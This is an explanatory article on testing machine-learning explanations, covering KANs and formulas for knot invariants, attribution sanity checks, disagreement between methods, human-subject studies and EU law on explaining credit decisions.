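The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A linear model using only the slope was also 78 per cent accurate, and the signature is roughly half the slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is −18.6, half of which is −9.3, and its signature is −8. Rounding −9.3 to the nearest even number would give −10, so the relationship is not exact.

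The first conjecture was that twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a constant multiple of the volume plus another constant. Several large datasets supported it, including one of about 1.7 million knots. The researchers then searched roughly 36,000 knots built from braids for counterexamples and found some.

The proof paper explains why the volume is not enough. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. The slope changes by about −9q, but twice the signature changes by only about −8q. The difference therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The final theorem corrects for this:

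|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

When the space around the knot contains a very short loop, as it does after many twists, the injectivity radius is small and the limit is looser. The constant c must be at least 0.234, and Davies and colleagues suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, lists eleven steps in the project and notes that machine learning contributed to only two, detecting that a relationship existed and narrowing the inputs to three. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, found the exceptions and proved the theorem. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were few inputs, millions of examples and a simple relationship. Later results with very small models make this more plausible. Still, topologists had studied these invariants for years without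 noticing the connection until the network led them to it.

### A KAN on the same knots

In *KAN*, Liu and colleagues returned to the problem with a [17, 1, 14] network, which has one output for each possible signature. The network has 31 curves and about 200 parameters, and it was 81.6 per cent accurate. *KAN* reports 78.0 per cent accuracy and 300,000 parameters for the earlier network, but the layer sizes that Davies and colleagues report give about 190,000 parameters.

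In the drawing of the KAN, strong curves are dark and weak ones are faint, so the three important inputs were visible without a separate attribution. The real part of μ mattered most. Liu and colleagues thought this contradicted the earlier study, which seemed to rank the imaginary part higher. But in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) found that the two labels were swapped in the original code and figure.

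Liu and colleagues then trained KANs on the three inputs and converted them into formulas.

| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians (the natural slope) | 83.1% |
| KAN with no hidden node | 62.6% |
| KAN with one hidden node | 71.9% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | 84.0% |
| The same shape, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Two KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% |

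The most accurate formula is a tangle of exponentials, sines and tangents. The fifth row is closest to the slope:

4.76λ Re(μ) / (3.09 Im(μ) + 6.05 Re(μ)² + 3.54 Im(μ)²)

To turn this formula into λ Re(μ)/|μ|², a mathematician would have to drop the first term in the denominator and make the other two coefficients equal. The expression equals Re(λ/μ), which has a geometric meaning, only after these changes. The KAN produced the approximate formula only after the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio, which they already knew.

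A network's basic operations also affect how easily it can represent the answer. In *CVKAN*, Wolff, Eilers and Jiang (2025) built KANs whose curves take complex numbers and tested them on the same knots. In principle, such a network can compute the slope with one hidden node, as the real part of exp(log λ − log μ). An ordinary KAN receives μ as two separate numbers and has to build the division from real-valued curves.

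Liu and colleagues also searched for relationships without choosing an output. They shuffled the columns of the table to create impossible knots, then trained 200 KANs to distinguish real knots from fake ones. The networks found three relationships, all already known. One was the connection with the signature, and another links the volume of the cusp to the size of the parallelogram. The paper gives this volume as λ times the real part of μ, but the volume is half the parallelogram's area, and that area is λ times the imaginary part of μ.

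### Was the comparison fair?

We can learn little about KANs from the comparison between 81.6 and 78.0 per cent, because the original network was probably undertrained. Its code stopped training at the first check that showed no improvement. Phan and colleagues trained an ordinary network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on the same data and reached 95.8 per cent, averaged over ten runs. They used a rough formula to put its size at 12,000 parameters, but its layer sizes give about 3,700. The KAN is not uniquely small either. A note in *KAN* mentions unpublished results in which an ordinary network with 60 parameters reached 80 per cent.

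A better network can predict the signature far more accurately than the slope does, so the other inputs must contain useful information. In the original study, Davies and colleagues concluded that the slope captured everything their network had learned from the geometry, because both were 78 per cent accurate. That network was undertrained, so although it gave the mathematicians a good lead, its accuracy was a poor guide to how much remained to be found. The new accuracy is compatible with the theorem, which limits the difference between the slope and twice the signature but does not require that difference to be random.

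Phan and colleagues tested a third kind of readable model on the knots, an additive model in which each curve takes a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a single input. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their weights. The real part of μ came first and λ second in all ten runs. The imaginary part of μ came third in seven runs, and the volume of the cusp came third in one of the others. This difference is smaller than it seems, because the imaginary part of μ can be calculated from that volume and λ. Phan and colleagues did not tell the model which inputs mattered, but they knew from the original study which ranking to expect, and they also took the choice of the signature as the output from that study.

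### What people supplied and what confirmed the results

| Method | What it contributed | What people supplied | What supported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for jets | A ranking of inputs and the direction of their effects | Physical quantities, then less correlated versions of them | Agreement with the principal components and with known physics |
| Formulas for jets | Explicit scores and a consistent choice of five inputs | The seven inputs and the tanh function | Repeated searches and a test on a second simulator |
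| Gradients for knots | A shortlist of three inputs | The invariants, the slope, the exceptions and the proof | Retraining on the three inputs, then a theorem |
| KAN for knots | The same shortlist and approximate formulas | The signature as the output and the assumption of a ratio | Comparison with the known slope |

Attribution was more useful for the knots than for the jets, partly because the mathematicians needed only a shortlist, which they could check by training a new network on its three inputs. The physicists also interpreted the signs and the order of the inputs, which depend much more on how the method treats correlations.

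Formulas had a different role in each problem. For the jets, the search produced a usable score, but several different expressions did equally well and no theory gave a reason to prefer one. For the knots, an expression with slightly wrong coefficients was almost as accurate as the slope, but it lacked the geometric meaning the mathematicians needed for a theorem. The KAN might have led them to the slope sooner, but its users already knew the slope, so we cannot tell whether someone would have recognised it from the KAN's formulas alone.

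## Testing an explanation before relying on it

The mathematicians could check what they learned about knots by proving a theorem, and the physicists could compare their results with established physics. Most analysts have no such check, so they have to test the explanation itself. A sensible first test is a problem with a known answer, because a method that fails there is not worth trying on the real model.

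### Planting a known answer

The evaluator keeps the real inputs but replaces the recorded outcomes with ones calculated from a chosen rule. Keeping the inputs preserves their correlations, which cause many failures. The evaluator then trains the same kind of model on the new outcomes, confirms that it has learned the rule, and runs the explanation method on the model.

Suppose the rule is f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) and the table has a third input, z, that does not affect the output. At (0.5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference for x and y, the correct Shapley values are 3.19 for x, 3.19 for y and 0 for z. Symbolic regression should return the formula, and a KAN should show a sine for x, a parabola for y and no active curve for z.

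Checking that the model has learned the rule shows whether an error comes from the model or from the explanation. In the simulated loan data of Ragodos and colleagues, for example, changing only the applicant's marital status and rerunning the network would have shown whether the network or SHAP caused the wrong sign.

Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this test that Bastings and colleagues devised for text classifiers. The evaluator adds a telltale word to the training texts, verifies that the classifier now relies on it, and counts how often the explanation method ranks that word near the top. This checks the explanation against what the model does, whereas comparing it with the words people would pick checks only whether it looks plausible.

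Widely used methods can fail such tests, as marginal Shapley values did on the outliers that Frye and colleagues planted. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the real model may depend on its inputs in ways that the planted rule does not reproduce.

### Removing and restoring inputs

The next test uses the real model. The evaluator ranks the inputs by the size of their attributions, then replaces them with reference values one at a time, starting with the largest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts with every input at its reference value and restores the top-ranked inputs first. In both tests, the evaluator should compare the result with the one from a random order.

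With (0, 0) as the reference, the Shapley values for f at (0.5, 0.5) are 1.96 for x and 0.53 for y. Removing x first lowers the output from 3.49 to 1.28 and then to 1, so the output after each removal averages 1.14. Removing y first lowers it to 2.72 and then to 1, an average of 1.86. The average is lower when x is removed first, which supports ranking x above y.

Unrealistic inputs can reverse this result. Suppose the data include a column z that always equals y, and a network has learned

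f(x, y) − 12(y − z)²

The second term is zero in every real case, so the training data give no reason to remove it. When all three inputs are 0.5, the network still outputs 3.49.

| Inputs set to 0 | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| y | −0.28 | 3.77 |
| z | 0.49 | 3.00 |
| y and z together | 2.72 | 0.77 |

Removing the variables one at a time makes y look most important and x least. But removing y alone creates a case where y and z differ, which never happens in the data. The resulting output of −0.28 is impossible for f, which is always positive. Removing y and z together avoids this problem and shows that x matters more. The single removals correctly describe how the software responds to strange inputs, but they are weak evidence of how it handles real cases.

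*Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026) gives a six-foot baby as an example of such an input. To find the contribution of age for a one-year-old, SHAP combines that age with heights from the whole dataset. If most people in the dataset are adults, six-foot babies get more weight in the average than two-foot ones.

A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real cases but behave differently on these inputs, so that the explanations look harmless. A removal test that uses the same kind of input could also miss the deception.

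Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent inputs. Using zeros did best at deletion, scoring 0.11 (lower is better), while the other versions scored 0.15 to 0.20. The version that did best at insertion, scoring 0.95 out of 1, draws replacements only from cases whose model output falls in a chosen range. It came sixth at deletion, though most differences in deletion scores were no larger than the variation between datasets and repeated samples.

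A stricter test, called infidelity, compares each change with the change that the attributions predict, and averages the squared differences. Even exact Shapley values can score poorly. At (0.5, 1), x has an attribution of 3.19, but removing x lowers f by 4.67 because its interaction with y disappears as well.

### Retraining without the inputs

Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") procedure, the evaluator deletes the top-ranked inputs from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. The evaluator compares this drop with the drop from deleting the same number of inputs at random. In the opposite version, the evaluator keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks how well a new model learns from them.

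With x and y spread uniformly from −1 to 1, the best model without x explains 18 per cent of the variance of f, and the best model without y explains 74 per cent. Over the whole dataset, x should therefore rank first.

The retraining test fails when inputs duplicate each other. If the table contains a copy of y, a model retrained without y uses the copy and loses no accuracy. An evaluator might conclude that the attribution to y was wrong, even if the original model relied heavily on y. Retraining measures how much unique information an input adds to the data, which can differ from how much a particular model uses that input.

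The test also takes a lot of computation. Testing five cut-off points with five random seeds requires training 25 new models, and the random comparison requires another 25. An outside auditor often has no access to the training data, so cannot run the test.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks of this. In one, the evaluator replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and computes the explanation again. In the other, the evaluator shuffles the outcomes in the training data, trains a new network and computes the explanation for that network. The explanation should change substantially in both checks.

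Some popular methods for images failed these checks. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network, failed both, according to the survey by Sarpong and Commey. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed both. The survey lists no published result for KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME, so an analyst who uses one of these has to run the checks themselves.

A ranking can persist after randomisation for a reason unrelated to the method's quality. Suppose a linear model has three inputs, and the case being explained differs from the reference by 10 units in the first and by 1 unit in each of the others. If the three coefficients are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the first input gets the largest attribution about 91 per cent of the time. The ranking is correct for each random model, but it mostly reflects how unusual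 the case is.

The randomisation check can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good. A program that printed random numbers would also pass, because its output would change after randomisation.

Shuffling the outcomes is also a useful test for formulas and KANs. Symbolic regression should then find no formula that predicts new data better than a constant, and a well-penalised KAN should lose nearly all its curves. If a detailed formula still appears, the search is fitting noise.

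### Repeating the explanation

Before relying on a single result, the evaluator should repeat it in three ways, changing only one thing each time:

- Different random seeds for the explanation method show its sampling error, which more evaluations can reduce.
- Different references show how far the answer depends on the comparison.
- Retrained models show whether a finding belongs to one model or to the training procedure in general.

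Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most Integrated Gradients attributions for the same model and input. They do not count this as an error, because attributions computed with different references answer different questions. It is an error to present one of those answers as the only one.

Checking an explanation against retrained models matters most for claims about the data, because the importance ranking of correlated inputs can change from one trained model to the next.

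Researchers have made tiny changes to a picture that left the prediction almost the same but completely altered a gradient-based explanation. For images, it is therefore also worth adding small random changes, recomputing the explanation each time and recording the largest shift in the attributions, although this may miss a change that an attacker would find.

Stability is no guarantee of accuracy, because a method that always named the same input would be perfectly stable.

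### When methods disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP vary the inputs and observe the output, and the other four use gradients.

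For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which have seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods appeared to agree more when the researchers counted only the inputs that two methods shared in their top five. But two random sets of five inputs out of seven share 71 per cent of their inputs on average, so this measure overstates agreement.

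Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 top-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, the two rankings had the same word in fewer than 10 per cent of these positions, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

On images, how well the methods agreed depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of similar pixels and ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

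These numbers do not show which methods were wrong, or whether any were. Three exact calculations for f at (0.5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference where one is needed, give three different pictures:

| Method | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 14.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.26 | 4.13 |
| Shapley value | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The gradient describes a tiny change at the point, and the other two divide the whole rise from the reference by different rules. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking, in order, that two methods explain the same output with the same inputs, that they use the same reference and treat absent inputs the same way, and that neither has a large sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks needs another explanation.

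Even different versions of Shapley values can disagree. In the 2026 study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the eight versions formed groups. Marginal averages agreed closely with a version that draws each absent input separately, but using zeros as the reference gave rankings that differed from both.

One response is to train the model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This may make the model easier to explain, but it also removes disagreement as a warning sign, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

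People often choose between conflicting explanations by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still not help anyone make a better decision. The most direct evidence on Shapley values comes from an experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving possible fraud, credit risk and similar problems. Each screen showed the case details and the model's risk score. Most also showed a chart of the four largest Shapley values with a short written reason for each, while a control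 group of cases had no explanation. The reviewers decided whether each case was a risk and said how confident they were.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. With conditional averages, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of reporting strong confidence to 61 per cent.

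The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the version with the best accuracy, the 95 per cent range for the odds of a correct decision is about 0.81 to 1.74 times the odds without an explanation. Someone who is normally right 75 per cent of the time could therefore be right between 71 and 84 per cent of the time with this version.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with this bias but does not directly show that explanations led people to accept wrong scores. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have followed the score, or those cases may have been hard for both the reviewers and the model.

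The effect on confidence is also hard to attribute to the Shapley values themselves, because the system approximated them with a neural network to respond quickly. The approximation identified the correct top input only 63 per cent of the time for conditional averages and 53 per cent for a version based on counterfactuals. These two versions raised confidence the most, so people became more confident after seeing explanations that often ranked the wrong input first.

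The removal tests did not predict which explanations people found clear. The version that used zeros had the best deletion score, but reviewers rated it the most confusing. The version they found clearest tied for the worst insertion score. The study used logistic regression and boosted trees, so explanations of deep networks might affect people differently. Removal scores are therefore no substitute for testing an explanation on a company's own staff.

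Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. They also cite a study of whether misleading explanations could persuade experts to use a racially biased model.

To test whether an explanation is useful or only persuasive, an experiment has to include cases where the model is wrong and measure whether people overrule it. It also needs a group that sees no explanation. Another group could see attributions from a different case, presented as if they were for this one. If these raise confidence as much as the real attributions do, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

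Testing matters more now that companies use language models to turn attributions into fluent paragraphs. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes financial institutions experimenting with such text for call-centre staff and compliance officers, and warns that it can be plausible without being faithful to the model. The text therefore needs its own test, for example a check of every input and direction of effect it mentions against the attributions.

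### What European law requires

A person refused credit needs an explanation for a different purpose, which is to understand and challenge the decision. The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated assessment, her creditworthiness was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that certain personal data had received equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

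The Court of Justice ruled that under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the system's complexity does not excuse failing to give one. This standard differs from that of an expert appointed by the Vienna court, who wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor.

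Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank could offer when its model is made of hundreds of decision trees and has no coefficients to show. Three of these options can be compared with the ruling.

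One way to explain a decision to an applicant is to name the input that mattered most, according to a local approximation such as SHAP. This helps show which data the model used, but it probably isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show what change would have reversed the decision, and its meaning depends on a reference that the applicant may never see.

Another option is to tell the applicant what change would have reversed the decision, such as having €1,000 less debt. This is closest to the Court's suggestion, and the bank can verify it by rerunning the model with that change. The applicant may still need to know which other data the model used.

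The last is a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. It may be the easiest to understand, but it meets the standard only if it describes the procedure the bank actually applied.

Sending the applicant a complicated fitted formula is not an explanation in the Court's sense. If the formula is a surrogate, it may also misdescribe the decision in cases where it differs from the model. A simple formula that makes the decision itself is better, because the bank can use it to calculate exactly which changes would have led to approval and then describe them in plain language.

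Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations are the wrong model for consumers. We expect judges to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired, and Górski wants the same from lenders. Applicants could then dispute the justification they were given. But a lender could write a convincing justification for a decision that the model made on other grounds, so the justification would still need checking against the model.

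Górski also points out that the EU's AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For consumer credit, the main provision is in the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods on properties that the AI Act seems to require. SHAP received 5 out of 5 for including the inputs that matter and leaving out those that don't. The researchers used their expert judgement to revise first drafts of the ratings from ChatGPT, and they say that the scores do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top score is hard to reconcile with the student example of Marques-Silva and Huang, where the only relevant input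 had a Shapley value of zero.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table shortens their items and adds equivalents for formulas and KANs.

| Item | Attribution | Formula | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Model, case and output scale | Whether it fits the data or a model's outputs | Whether it is the predictor or a copy |
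| 2. Inputs | Grouping, and how charts display the values | Units, rescaling and inputs left out | Rescaling and any inputs added by hand |
| 3. Reference | Values used for comparison | Range of the fitted points | Range of data reaching each curve |
| 4. Absent inputs | Value function | How the analyst sampled the points | How the analyst sampled the training data |
| 5. Procedure | Estimator and sampling method | Program, operators and complexity measure | Shape, grid, penalties and pruning |
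| 6. Guarantees | Axioms that hold and fail | Checks of units and limiting cases | Whether the data determine the curves |
| 7. Randomness | Evaluations, seeds and standard errors | Number of runs and of different formulas | Results with other seeds and grids |
| 8. Sanity check | Random weights or shuffled outcomes | Search on shuffled outcomes | Training on shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Measured quality | A test of faithfulness and one of stability | Error against the model and on new data | The same, before and after naming curves |
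| 10. Known risks | Correlated inputs, manipulation | Rival formulas that fit equally well | Curves that cancel each other |

The checklist lets a reader see which claims the evidence supports. It sets no pass marks, so a poor explanation can satisfy it as long as the report is honest. An invented entry for a formula reads: "PySR fitted exp(sin(3.14x) + y·y) to 5,000 outputs of the network, with x and y between −1 and 1. Nine of ten runs returned this formula, and one replaced y·y with a cosine. The average error against the network was 0.02 on new points in the same range. We did not test the formula outside that range."
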